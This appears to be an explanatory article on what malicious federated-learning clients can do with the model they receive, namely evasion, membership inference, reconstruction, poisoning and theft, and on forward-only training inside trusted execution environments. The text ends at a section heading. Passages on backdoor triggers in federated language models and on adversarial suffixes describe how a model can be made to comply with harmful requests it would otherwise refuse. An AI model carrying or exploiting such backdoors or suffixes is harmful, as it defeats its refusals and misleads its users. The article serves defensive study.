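# White-box attacks by federated learning clients, and forward-only training inside trusted execution environments

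## What does a federated learning client hold, and what does a trusted execution environment protect?

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices. For example, a company may want to improve its phone keyboard by learning from what people type, but that text includes passwords and private messages. So the company's server sends a model to the phones, each phone trains the model on its own text, and the server combines the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They called the devices *clients*.

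Federated learning keeps data on each client device, such as a phone, by sending the model there. Anyone who controls the phone, including its owner or malware with enough privileges, can examine the model and use it to prepare attacks. One proposed remedy puts the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the device that the hardware closes off even from the operating system. It also replaces backpropagation, the usual training procedure, with one that only runs the model forwards and reports a few numbers to the server. Feng, Pang and colleagues (2023) presented such forward-only training in *BAFFLE* as a good fit for TEEs, which have little memory.

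### One round of federated averaging

A neural network's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The server starts with some initial weights $w_0$ and improves them in rounds. Round $t$ goes like this:

1. The server picks a random group of clients and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples. It splits them into small batches $b$, and for each batch it computes the gradient of the loss $\ell$ (the loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are) and moves the weights a small step downhill: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. It may pass over its data several times.
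3. The client sends its changed weights $w_{t+1}^k$ back.
4. The server takes a weighted average, $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$, where $n$ is the number of examples the participating clients hold between them. A client with 600 examples counts twice as much as a client with 300.

If every client takes one step on all its data, averaging the weights is equivalent to averaging the gradients. McMahan and colleagues call this case FedSGD. They let clients take many steps because communication was the bottleneck. They assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and reported that local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The larger of their two networks for recognising handwritten digits had 1,663,370 weights, so at four bytes per weight, each client would download and upload about 6.7 MB each way per round. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente, Soares and Jakovetić,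 2025) still describes a round as a download to a small cohort of clients, local training, and an upload.

### Forward pass, backpropagation and two gradients

After the download, the client holds the full set of weights in memory alongside its own data, and step 2 adds more.

A network is a stack of layers. In the simplest kind, layer $l$ takes the output $h_{l-1}$ of the layer below, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W_l$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$:

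$$a_l = W_l h_{l-1}, \qquad h_l = \sigma(a_l), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

A *forward pass* runs this computation from the input $x$ to the prediction, then compares the prediction with the right answer $y$ to get the loss. The intermediate outputs $h_l$ are the *activations*. A client that needs only the loss can discard each activation as soon as the next layer has used it.

*Backpropagation* works out how the loss would change if each weight changed a little. It starts at the loss and applies the chain rule downwards. Write $g_l$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_l$. Then

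$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_l} = g_l\, h_{l-1}^{\top}, \qquad g_{l-1} = \left(W_l^{\top} g_l\right) \odot \sigma'(a_{l-1}),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The left-hand formula is the *gradient with respect to the weights*, which the client needs for its downhill step. It contains $h_{l-1}$, so in the standard procedure the client has to keep the activations of every layer from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches them. That is the memory cost which Feng and colleagues want to avoid.

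The recursion can continue past the first layer. One more multiplication, $W_1^{\top} g_1$, gives the *gradient with respect to the input*, which describes how the loss would change if the picture or sentence were slightly different. Ordinary training doesn't need this gradient because the training example is fixed, but it is useful to an attacker.

A model with a single weight shows how the weight gradient and the input gradient differ. Let the prediction be $wx$ and the loss $(wx-y)^2$, with $w=3$, $x=2$ and $y=5$. The prediction is 6 and the loss is 1. The gradient with respect to the weight is $2(wx-y)x = 4$, and the gradient with respect to the input is $2(wx-y)w = 6$. Both contain the error $wx-y$, but it is multiplied by the data $x$ in the weight gradient and by the model's weight $w$ in the input gradient. Gradients in deep networks are more complicated, but the same difference remains.

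The two gradients are used in different attacks. A server that receives weight gradients, or equivalent weight changes, can try to reconstruct the data from them. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that in the extreme case of a model whose input lists which words occur in a text, the nonzero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. A client can also use weight gradients to steer the shared model somewhere harmful. In an evasion attack, the attacker uses the input gradient to change an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that following this gradient is an effective way to find such inputs.

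### White-box and black-box access

An attacker with *white-box access* can read the weights, and so can compute either gradient, or any activation, for any input. An attacker with *black-box access* can only submit inputs and see outputs. *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) has a typical black-box adversary, an outsider who queries a deployed model through its prediction interface and sees only the probabilities it returns.

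*An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies* (2020) observes that a client in federated averaging has white-box access because the server sends it the weights. NIST defines "white-box" more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and calls an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data "grey-box". A federated client is grey-box by that definition, since it cannot see the other clients' data. Writers on federated learning mostly use "white-box" more loosely. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), for example, requires only complete access to the learning algorithm and the parameters. From here on, "white-box" has this looser sense.

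An attacker without white-box access can still construct adversarial examples from queries alone. NIST lists several ways to do this, including zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient by comparing the model's outputs on nearby inputs. In their survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) report that access to the weights adds little to membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training data), whereas almost all attacks that reconstruct training data need parameters or gradients. Withholding the weights from a client should therefore greatly hinder some attacks but barely affect others.

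### Two directions of distrust

Much of the privacy literature on federated learning is about attacks by the server. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) distinguishes an *honest-but-curious* server, which follows the protocol but studies whatever it receives, from a *malicious* one, which departs from the protocol. In *No More Guessing* (2026), a malicious server alters the weights it sends out to recover clients' data from the updates they return. This works because the clients load whatever weights they receive without checking them.

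*Secure aggregation*, the standard defence against a server that reads individual updates, is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' reports. In one version, the clients agree on random numbers, called masks, that add up to zero, and each client adds its own mask to its report. Suppose three clients want to report 5, 7 and 9, and agree on the masks 100, −30 and −70. The server receives 105, −23 and −61, which add up to 21, the sum of the original reports. It cannot work out any individual report as long as it cannot guess the masks. *BAFFLE* uses masks of this kind, and real protocols add steps for agreeing on them.

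What follows mainly concerns distrust in the opposite direction, where a client attacks the model, or attacks other clients through it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, defines this attacker as someone with root access to the device (control over its operating system), either by design or by breaking in. An honest-but-curious attacker inspects every message from the server, including successive versions of the model, in the rounds the device joins. A malicious attacker also tampers with the training. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) treats such clients as insiders who can damage the model during training and prepare evasion attacks to use afterwards.

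Secure aggregation does not protect against white-box attacks by clients, because the weights still arrive on the client's device in readable form. It also makes a false report harder to detect, because the server receives only the sum of the clients' reports.

### What a trusted execution environment provides

Root access is powerful because an operating system can normally read the memory of every program it runs. Encryption protects data on a disk or network, but the processor has to decrypt the data to compute with them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes data in use as the remaining gap in protection, and defines confidential computing as protecting those data by computing in a hardware-based, attested TEE.

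The protected area inside a TEE is an *enclave*. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes it as a memory and processor environment isolated from all other processes on the machine. The user must still trust the hardware and the software inside the enclave, but not the operating system or the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines). Mo and colleagues include the device's owner among the possible adversaries, which is the case that would concern the operator of a federated learning server.

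A TEE supplies three things that matter for a federated client.

The hardware provides isolation by blocking outside code from reading or altering the enclave's memory. The enclave's code communicates with the rest of the device only through the inputs it accepts and the outputs it releases.

An enclave uses sealed storage to save a secret, such as a model, on the device's ordinary disk. It encrypts the secret with a key that the processor derives from its own hardware and the enclave's identity (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments*). The device's owner can copy or delete the file but cannot decrypt it.

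*Remote attestation.* The server is somewhere else, and anyone can write a program that claims to be an enclave. So before the server sends anything valuable it asks for a signed statement from the hardware about which code the enclave is running. The exchange has four steps:

1. As the device loads its system software and the enclave, the hardware records a measurement of each piece, in effect a fingerprint of the code.
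2. The hardware signs the measurements with a private key that never leaves it.
3. A verifier, which the chip's manufacturer may run, checks the signature against the matching public key and compares the measurements with known good values.
4. The party that asked for the check reads the verdict and decides whether to go ahead.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an Internet Engineering Task Force document, describes a use case very close to this one. A manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from the people who buy its devices, so it releases the model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, only after attestation succeeds.

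Attestation typically shows only that a particular program is running. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* stresses that somebody still has to establish that the program does what it should. Attestation also gives the server no assurance about the data that the owner feeds to the enclave.

Chip makers have built TEEs in several ways, and three families cover most of the work on federated clients:

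- *Arm TrustZone* divides a device into a Normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system, and a Secure world whose resources the Normal world cannot reach. Mann (2018), in *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization*, dates it to 2003, and Mo and colleagues call it the most widely used TEE on mobile devices.
- *Intel SGX* lets a single application set up enclaves of its own, and encrypts their contents on the way between the processor and main memory.
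- *TEEs for whole virtual machines*, such as AMD SEV, Intel TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, isolate a complete guest system, so that existing programs can run inside with little or no change. Of these, Mo and colleagues list Arm's design as suitable for mobile devices.

### The client with an enclave

Suppose a client does all its local training inside an enclave. The server attests the enclave, then sends it the weights over an encrypted channel. The owner's data enter from the part of the device outside the enclave. The table shows what the owner can read with and without this arrangement, assuming that the whole computation fits in the enclave and that the isolation holds.

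| Item | When the client holds it | Readable without an enclave | Readable with all training in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local training data | Throughout | Yes | Yes; the owner supplies them |
| Weights from the server | From the download onwards | Yes | No |
| Activations | From the forward pass until backpropagation has used them | Yes | No |
| Gradients | From backpropagation until the downhill step | Yes | No |
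| Changed weights | From the first step until the upload | Yes | No, if the enclave encrypts them for the server |

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* says that a TEE on the client may limit what an attacker with root access can see and influence. Its list of threats has a separate entry for the finished model, which may be deployed to hundreds of millions of devices. If those devices run the model outside a TEE, anyone with full control of one of them gets white-box access to the final weights, even if the clients protected earlier versions during training.

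## What can a malicious client do with the model it is sent?

A client that holds the weights can look for inputs that fool the model, probe it for information about other people's data, poison it by sending back updates that corrupt it, or keep a copy. Some of these attacks would work nearly as well if the client could only query the model, and one kind of poisoning works without seeing the model.

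### Evasion

The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) repeats the standard illustration of an adversarial example, in which an image classifier labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after changes to the image too small to notice.

The usual way to find such changes, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps using the input gradient, each of which costs one forward and one backward pass. Despite its name, it climbs the loss:

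$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(w; x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and the sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the same small amount $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker allows itself, for example at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. If a step exceeds this limit, $\Pi$ moves the input back to the nearest permitted point.

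In the earlier single-weight model, $w=3$, $x=2$, $y=5$ and the loss is 1. The input gradient is positive, so the attacker increases $x$. With steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.25 on the total change, $x$ goes to 2.1, then 2.2, then 2.3, which $\Pi$ reduces to 2.25. The prediction is now 6.75 and the loss has risen to about 3.06.

In federated averaging, every client receives the same weights, so an input that raises the loss to 3.06 on the attacker's copy does the same on every other copy. The attack also works when the victim's weights differ slightly. If a victim has trained a little further, to $w=3.1$, the same change to $x$ raises its loss from 1.44 to 3.90. But if the victim has $w=2$, the change moves its prediction from 4 to 4.5, which is closer to the correct value.

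*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* turns this into a bound. Suppose the loss changes by at most $\iota$ for each unit of distance between two sets of weights. Then for an adversarial example $x'$, an attacker with weights $w_A$ and a victim with weights $w_V$,

$$\left|\ell(w_A; x', y) - \ell(w_V; x', y)\right| \le \iota\,\lVert w_A - w_V \rVert.$$

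If the victim's weights are close to the attacker's, its loss must be close too. The attack may still succeed when the weights are far apart, but in the paper's experiments the success rate dropped sharply as the distance grew. The experiments simulated 10 or 100 clients classifying small photographs or house numbers, with an attacker that used only its own locally trained copy of the model. Without a defence, accuracy on the adversarial examples was below 1% for all four attack methods, even when the clients had quite different mixes of data.

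None of this shows how much the attacker gains from being a client. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022) compared an insider, who attacks using its copy of the shared model, with an outsider, who uses a substitute model. They split each data set unevenly among 40 clients, trained for 150 rounds, and ran attacks of ten gradient steps. They then repeated the comparison with adversarial training, in which clients add correctly labelled adversarial examples to their training data.

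| Data and training method | Accuracy on normal inputs | Accuracy under the insider's attack | Accuracy under the outsider's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), ordinary | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CelebA (faces), ordinary | 78% | 0% | 13% |
| CelebA, adversarial | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| Fake News (articles), ordinary | 61% | 0% | 25% |
| Fake News, adversarial | 61% | 0% | 61% |

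On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, an outsider without the weights does almost as much damage as an insider who has them. After adversarial training, the insider does much more damage than the outsider, because the model resists the outsider's examples but the insider can search for weaknesses that remain in this particular model. Hiding the weights therefore helps most when the operator has already hardened the model. The outsider in this experiment was a strong one, because its substitute model came from the same federated training method with a different random seed. A real outsider might struggle to get a substitute as good.

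Kim and colleagues also gave clients related but different models, adapted to their own data. Combined with adversarial training, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the insider's attack from 30% to 48%, while accuracy on normal inputs fell from 80% to 66%. The improvement under attack fits the explanation that insider attacks work so well because all clients run the same model. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks* reports better results for its own defence, which combines adversarial training with an input filter. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 80–85% when clients had similar data and 50–57% when they did not. But the two papers limited the perturbations differently, so their percentages are hard to compare.

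A client's training data also helps it attack the model, even without the weights. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (2023), malicious clients behave normally throughout training, then pool their data and train a substitute model. Adversarial examples made with the substitute transferred better to the real model when the attackers trained the substitute in a federated manner, as the real model had been.

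The same attacks work on larger networks. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber, 2023) describes a client that copies an image model from its own memory, computes a pattern that fools it, and puts stickers with that pattern on road signs so that other vehicles running the same model misread them. The researchers tested attacks on unprotected models as a baseline for their enclave-based defence, Pelta, using digital changes to images instead of stickers. They chose 1,000 images that each model classified correctly. After 20 steps of projected gradient descent, the models, which included large vision transformers, classified between 0% and 2.9% of them correctly. A single large step was much less reliable, leaving accuracy between 3.3% and 84.8%.

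Language models need a different search because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. An attacker can look for a suffix, an odd string of text that makes the model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as well established that suffixes found on one model can work on another, and studies why some transfer better. It finds that successful suffixes mostly push the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal. Clients that share one language model are easier targets, since their copies have the same weights as the one the attacker used to find the suffix. Personalisation, or different instructions placed before the user's request, could still stop the suffix from working.

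Evasion harms other clients and anyone else who later uses the model on inputs the attacker can influence, such as incoming email. The server is unlikely to notice, because the attacker can follow the training protocol perfectly and search for evasive inputs offline.

### Membership inference

If several hospitals train a model together, an attacker who has a person's record could use membership inference to find out whether that person was a patient at one of them.

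The attack works because gradient descent lowers the loss on training examples and pushes their gradients towards zero. If the single-weight model trains only on the record $x=2$, $y=5$, it ends up at $w=2.5$, where the gradient is zero. For a record it has not seen, $x=3$, $y=8$, the gradient is $2(7.5-8)\times 3 = -3$. A large network has millions of such gradients, and their pattern can differ between members and non-members even when the model's predictions generalise well.

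*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) presents the classic white-box membership inference attack. For each target record, the attacker runs the model forwards and backwards and collects the loss, outputs, activations and gradients with respect to the weights. The attacker repeats this for versions of the model from several rounds, then feeds everything into a second neural network that estimates the probability that the record was in the training data.

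With four participants, one of them the attacker, this passive attack was right 62.4% of the time on Texas hospital records, 65.8% on shopping records and up to 73.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. However, the attacker had a lot of help, because it trained its second network using records it already knew to be members, 4,000 in the hospital experiment and 15,000 in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

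The *active* version also interferes with the training. The attacker moves its weights uphill on the target record before uploading them:

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma\, \nabla_w \ell(w; x, y),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the push. If another client has the record, its own training quickly brings the loss back down. If nobody has it, the loss tends to stay high. By watching the next few versions of the model, the attacker can tell the two cases apart more easily. Accuracy rose to between 66.4% and 76.7%.

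The survey by Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi concluded that access to a model's weights adds little to membership inference. That seems to fit most of the results from Nasr and colleagues, who compared white-box and black-box attacks on fully trained models outside federated learning. Access to the activations added almost nothing to what the outputs revealed, and gradients improved attack accuracy by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the model and data. The largest gain was for a network called DenseNet, from 67.7% to 74.3%. However, the paper's introduction gives the black-box accuracy for DenseNet as 54.5%, which would make the gain almost 20 points, so the survey's conclusion may not hold for that network.

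The number of clients matters more. In one experiment with CIFAR-100, the passive attacker's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two participants to 67.2% with five. Some algebra shows why. An attacker $j$ that takes part in a round knows its own upload $w_{t+1}^j$ and can read the new shared model at the next download. If it also knows its share of the data, it can subtract its own contribution:

$$\sum_{k \ne j} \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k = w_{t+1} - \frac{n_j}{n} w_{t+1}^j.$$

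With two participants, the remainder is the other client's upload multiplied by a known number, but with a thousand it is a combination of 999 uploads, and one person's record has very little effect on it.

More recent attacks do better, but still in small federations. *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an active attack that trains on the target records with wrong labels. If an honest client holds a target with its correct label, that client's training undoes the effect, and the attacker sees the model classify the record correctly again. The server might discard an update that points in an unusual direction, so the attacker mixes in enough gradients from correctly labelled examples to keep the angle between its update and any honest update no larger than the largest angle between two honest ones.

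On the Texas hospital records, with plain averaging and data spread evenly across clients, this attack reached 89.7% accuracy, against 82.6% for gradient ascent and 64.3% for a passive attack. For those figures, the attacker could see the honest clients' updates, which an ordinary client can't. Without those updates, the new attack still reached 84.3%. But the paper reports each attack's accuracy in its best round, and a real attacker would not know which round that was. Accuracy also fell as the federation grew from 8 to 30 clients with one attacker among them. A phone keyboard may have millions of users, so results from 30 clients are little guide to the risk there. They are more relevant to a handful of hospitals.

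Reviews describe active attacks as more accurate than passive ones but easier to detect. Bai et al. (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, observe that passive attacks are hard to detect because they don't change the model. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) reports that comparing the gradient for a guessed record with an actual gradient can outperform methods based on the loss. This comparison is mostly useful to a server, or to a participant in a very small federation, because an ordinary client never receives another client's individual gradient.

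An attacker can also use the sequence of models without examining their internals. *United We Defend* (2026) tests seven attacks that follow a record over many rounds. One of them, FTA, measures how fast the model's confidence or loss on the record changes from round to round, without training a second network. A client that could query each new version but not read its weights could run much the same attack.

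### Reconstruction of other clients' data

Reconstruction is a more ambitious attack because the attacker tries to produce a record it doesn't already have. A server that receives one client's update can do this much more easily than another client can. Clients have two main ways to attempt it.

Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz described one such attack in 2017. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces fake examples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. The shared model serves as the discriminator. Suppose a victim has images of a class that the attacker has never seen, such as one person's face. The attacker trains a generator until the shared model confidently assigns its images to that class, then adds those images to their own training data under a different label. The model can then separate the two labels only by learning finer details of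 the real face from the victim's data, and the attacker uses the improved model to refine the fakes.

This attack needs white-box access because the generator learns from gradients that pass through the shared model. The attack is limited because the generator produces something typical of the class, which may not resemble any single training example. The leak is serious if the class is one person's face, but if the class is "dogs", the attacker learns only roughly what dogs look like.

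The other route is to work backwards from the changes in the model. Many network layers add a constant, called a *bias*, to each output. In the earlier notation, the gradient for the $i$-th bias in the first layer is $g_{1,i}$, and the gradients for the weights feeding the same output are $g_{1,i}\,x$. If the update comes from a single example, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the input $x$ exactly.

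This no longer works when gradients from several clients are averaged. Suppose two clients contribute one example each, with inputs 10 and 20, and their bias gradients are 1 and 3. The summed weight gradient is $1\times 10 + 3\times 20 = 70$ and the summed bias gradient is 4. Dividing gives 17.5, which is neither input. The attacker can subtract its own contribution, but the rest is still a mixture of the other clients' examples, and several local training steps per client make those examples even harder to recover. More sophisticated attacks also have to separate this mixture.

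Some text models leak partial information more readily. McMahan and colleagues pointed out a case where the gradient reveals which words a user typed. Melis and colleagues relied on this leak in an attack on collaborative learning, but Nasr and colleagues point out that the attack required very small batches and an upload after every batch. In federated averaging, clients process all their data between uploads and the server combines many clients' updates, so a participant would learn at most that someone in the group used a word.

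The evidence for reconstruction by a participant is therefore weaker than for evasion or membership inference. Reconstruction looks plausible when there are few clients or when a class corresponds to one person, but much harder in a large federation.

### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attack's success depends on how much influence the client has over the shared model. Reading the model's weights helps with only some versions of the attack.

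The simplest attack is *data poisoning*, in which the client runs the training program unchanged but feeds it bad data. Kim and colleagues had 10 of their 40 clients scramble the labels on their training examples, and the accuracy of the shared model fell. Those clients didn't need to look at the weights. They only needed to take part in training and control their own data, as every client does.

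A subtler attack is to plant a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen. In an example from *FedGraph* (2026), a paper on defending federated language models, the clean model labels a favourable film review "Positive", but the attacked model labels it "Negative" when the made-up word "BadMagic" appears in the middle. The same kind of trigger can make a model comply with a request for help with insurance fraud, which it would normally refuse. To plant the backdoor, a client adds training examples that pair the trigger with the desired answer, then trains the model as usual.

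*Model poisoning* goes further, since the client sends an update that honest training would never have produced. Here the weights are useful. Suppose a client wants the shared model to become some target $w^\ast$. If the other clients' changes are small enough to ignore, it can upload

$$w_{t+1}^j = w_t + \frac{n}{n_j}\left(w^\ast - w_t\right).$$

The server multiplies this change by $n_j/n$ when it averages, which leaves exactly $w^\ast$. The attacker needs $w_t$ to choose a sensible target, for instance by fine-tuning the current model on triggered examples, and to compute the difference between the two. With 1,000 equally weighted clients, it has to multiply that difference by 1,000. A server can block this by limiting the size of each update, but under secure aggregation it can't see individual updates, so clients would have to prove that theirs are within the limit.

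To avoid such a filter, an attacker can use the weights to make its update look ordinary, as Mo, Li and colleagues did with their mixture of gradients. Queyrut and colleagues mention that a client with white-box access can also poison the model by finding adversarial examples on its own copy and training on them with wrong labels. A client that can't read the weights can still poison the model but has less control over the result.

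Researchers disagree about how much harm poisoning does in practice. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks* criticises earlier work for assuming that the attacker controls 10% to 25% of all clients, which would mean more than 10 million users for an app the size of Google's keyboard. It cites a review in which Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that most poisoning attacks fail to achieve their claimed effect at realistic scale, even against servers with no special defence. The paper therefore argues for studying evasion, where a single attacker is enough.

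The findings for language models are more worrying. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes backdoors that use rare words as triggers, and others that the attacker plants in the base model before federated training starts. Honest clients' training should be less likely to erase a backdoor with a rare trigger, because their text seldom contains the trigger. Most federated language-model training uses methods such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) finds such systems highly vulnerable to malicious clients and reports that the usual statistical filters fail on LoRA updates. It proposes a classifier that recognises malicious updates, but the classifier may work poorly with a base model other than the one it was built for, and may become less reliable as training changes the model.

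*FedGraph* compares every client's update with every other client's. For 1,000 clients that is about 500,000 comparisons, and the paper estimates 30–40% extra overhead, which it describes as manageable. Both *FedGraph* and the *Safe-FedLLM* classifier examine individual updates, so neither is easy to combine with secure aggregation.

The two groups of findings may be compatible. A company that fine-tunes a language model with a few dozen others has far more influence on the result than a phone has when training a keyboard model, and a backdoor can succeed while overall accuracy hardly changes. Hiding the weights does not prevent data poisoning in either setting.

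### Theft of the model

A malicious client can steal the model by reading the weights from memory and saving them. This takes no machine learning, and the copy is exact, unlike an imitation trained on the model's outputs to an attacker's queries.

The loss falls mainly on whoever paid for the model. When a model is trained from scratch, an early copy may be worth little, but the copies improve with each round, and a client selected near the end receives a nearly finished model. Fine-tuning exposes a valuable model from the first round. Queyrut and colleagues describe this case, in which a server sends an expensive pre-trained model to clients for fine-tuning. With LoRA, a client may upload only a few megabytes, but it usually needs the entire base model to train, so it can steal far more than it uploads.

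A stolen copy also makes some of the other attacks easier. The thief can search for adversarial examples with no limit on queries. The search can continue after the thief leaves the federation or is excluded from later rounds, because the server cannot take back the copy. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks* includes former clients among its attackers. Their copies go out of date as training continues, and the paper's finding about distance between weights suggests that their adversarial examples would gradually become less effective. This decline stops once the operator finishes training and deploys a final version.

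The table sets out what each attack needs.

| Attack | Who suffers | What the attacker needs | Would black-box access be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Other clients and later users of the model | Gradients with respect to the input, computed from the weights | Often; the weights help most against a model with adversarial training |
| Passive membership inference | People in other clients' data | Outputs or losses on a record, preferably over several rounds; weight gradients improve accuracy | Largely, with some loss of accuracy |
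| Active membership inference | People in other clients' data | The right to send updates, plus a way to check how the model responds to the record | For checking the response, yes; for computing a tailored update, no |
| Reconstruction by a participant | People in other clients' data | Gradients through the shared model, or successive versions of its weights | Mostly not for the methods described here |
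| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Everyone who uses the shared model | Control of the client's own training data | Yes; the attack doesn't even require queries |
| Model poisoning with a tailored update | Everyone who uses the shared model | The weights and the right to send any update | No, though the attacker could still send crude, damaging updates |
| Theft | The model's owner | The weights | Only for making an imitation |

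## Is it backpropagation that exposes the model?

Several of these attacks need the weights, and Feng and colleagues blame the way clients train. The abstract of *BAFFLE* lists white-box vulnerability, alongside extra computation and storage, as a cost of running backpropagation on clients. Read on its own, that implies that clients would stop threatening the model if they stopped running backpropagation. The paper's full argument is longer and depends on an enclave:

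1. The server cannot fully trust its clients.
2. A client needs the weights to compute gradients, so the server keeps sending them.
3. A client that can read the weights can carry out white-box attacks.
4. An enclave would let the device compute with the weights while hiding them from its owner.
5. Backpropagation needs more memory than an enclave offers.
6. Forward passes need much less memory, and the server can estimate the gradient from their results.

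If all six hold, clients that the server doesn't trust can help train a model they cannot read. Feng and colleagues accept that ordinary federated learning is better when clients are trustworthy and well equipped. The short version is flawed because a client needs the weights to run the model forwards as well as backwards.

### A forward-only client still holds the weights

In each round of *BAFFLE*, the server sends all clients the current weights and a seed. Each client perturbs the weights, runs forward passes and returns loss differences. In the published algorithm, running this computation in a TEE is optional. Without the TEE, the device's owner can read the weights, just as in federated averaging.

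In the earlier single-weight model, $w=3$, $x=2$ and $y=5$. The server sends the weight and a seed, from which the client generates the perturbation 0.1. With the weight at 3.1, the prediction is 6.2 and the loss is 1.44. With the weight at 2.9, the prediction is 5.8 and the loss is 0.64. The client reports the difference, 0.80. The server divides it by 0.2, the distance between the two weights, and gets 4, the same weight gradient that backpropagation would give.

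The client has helped with training without computing a gradient, but it still holds the weight, $w=3$. Its owner can substitute that into $2(wx-y)w$ to get the input gradient, 6, so increasing $x$ will raise the loss. The owner could also get the gradient from forward passes alone, by perturbing the input instead of the weight. At $x=2.1$ the loss is 1.69 and at $x=1.9$ it is 0.49, and $(1.69-0.49)/0.2 = 6$. This takes many forward passes in a large model, so it is much quicker to load the weights into ordinary machine-learning software and get the exact gradient from one forward and one backward pass.

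Queyrut and colleagues make the same point about clients in general. An attacker can read gradients from the device's memory if the device computes them, or calculate them from the weights and activations if the device is instructed not to.

Other forward-only methods also give clients the model's weights. In *Efficient Zeroth-Order Federated Finetuning of Language Models on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025), the server broadcasts the model's parameters and clients return only seeds and single numbers. In *Warming Up for Zeroth-Order Federated Pre-Training with Low Resource Clients* (2025), clients perturb weights they hold locally.

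A client may hold the whole model even when the server never sends it again after the start. This is how DeComFL works, a method that Li, Ying and colleagues (2024) presented in *Achieving Dimension-Free Communication in Federated Learning via Zeroth-Order Optimization*. Each client keeps its own copy and updates it with

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a random direction that the client generates from a seed, and $g_t$ is the clients' average estimate of the slope in that direction. If $w_t=3$, $z_t=1$, $g_t=4$ and $\eta=0.05$, the client calculates that the new weight is 2.8. A client that missed some rounds receives the seeds and slopes for those rounds and catches up in the same way. Li and colleagues report that fine-tuning a language model with 1.3 billion weights took about 1 MB of communication in total, whereas conventional methods need about 10 GB per client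 in each round. The client nevertheless ends up with every version of the model that it trains.

A client could also train by backpropagation without being able to read the model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a scheme in which the server encrypts the weights homomorphically, so that the client can compute on them without decrypting them. The client's update is encrypted too. This is far too slow for most deep networks, but it shows that the model is exposed when the client holds readable weights.

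### Exposure by possession and exposure by computation

The examples so far involve *exposure by possession*, in which the attacker can read the weights and calculate whatever else it wants. Backpropagation can also cause *exposure by computation*, in which the attacker cannot read the weights but sees a revealing value that the training program has computed.

Suppose an enclave hides the weight 3 but releases the input gradient, 6. The owner then knows which way to change $x$ without knowing the weight. The same can happen in a deep network if only a middle layer is inside the enclave. Backpropagation has to pass gradients through that layer to the earlier ones, and Queyrut and colleagues point out that the attacker can read those gradients in ordinary memory. Their defence therefore hides the layers nearest the input.

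If the entire backward pass stays inside the enclave and the update leaves encrypted, the owner sees none of these gradients. Forward-only training computes no exact gradients, but its loss differences leave the enclave. In the single-weight model, an owner who knows the example and the perturbation can recover the weight from one loss difference, by writing it as $0.8(2w-5)$ and setting it equal to 0.80, which gives $w=3$. This calculation doesn't carry over directly to a network with millions of weights, because it has far more unknowns than the number of loss differences a client reports in one round.

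### A test on phone models

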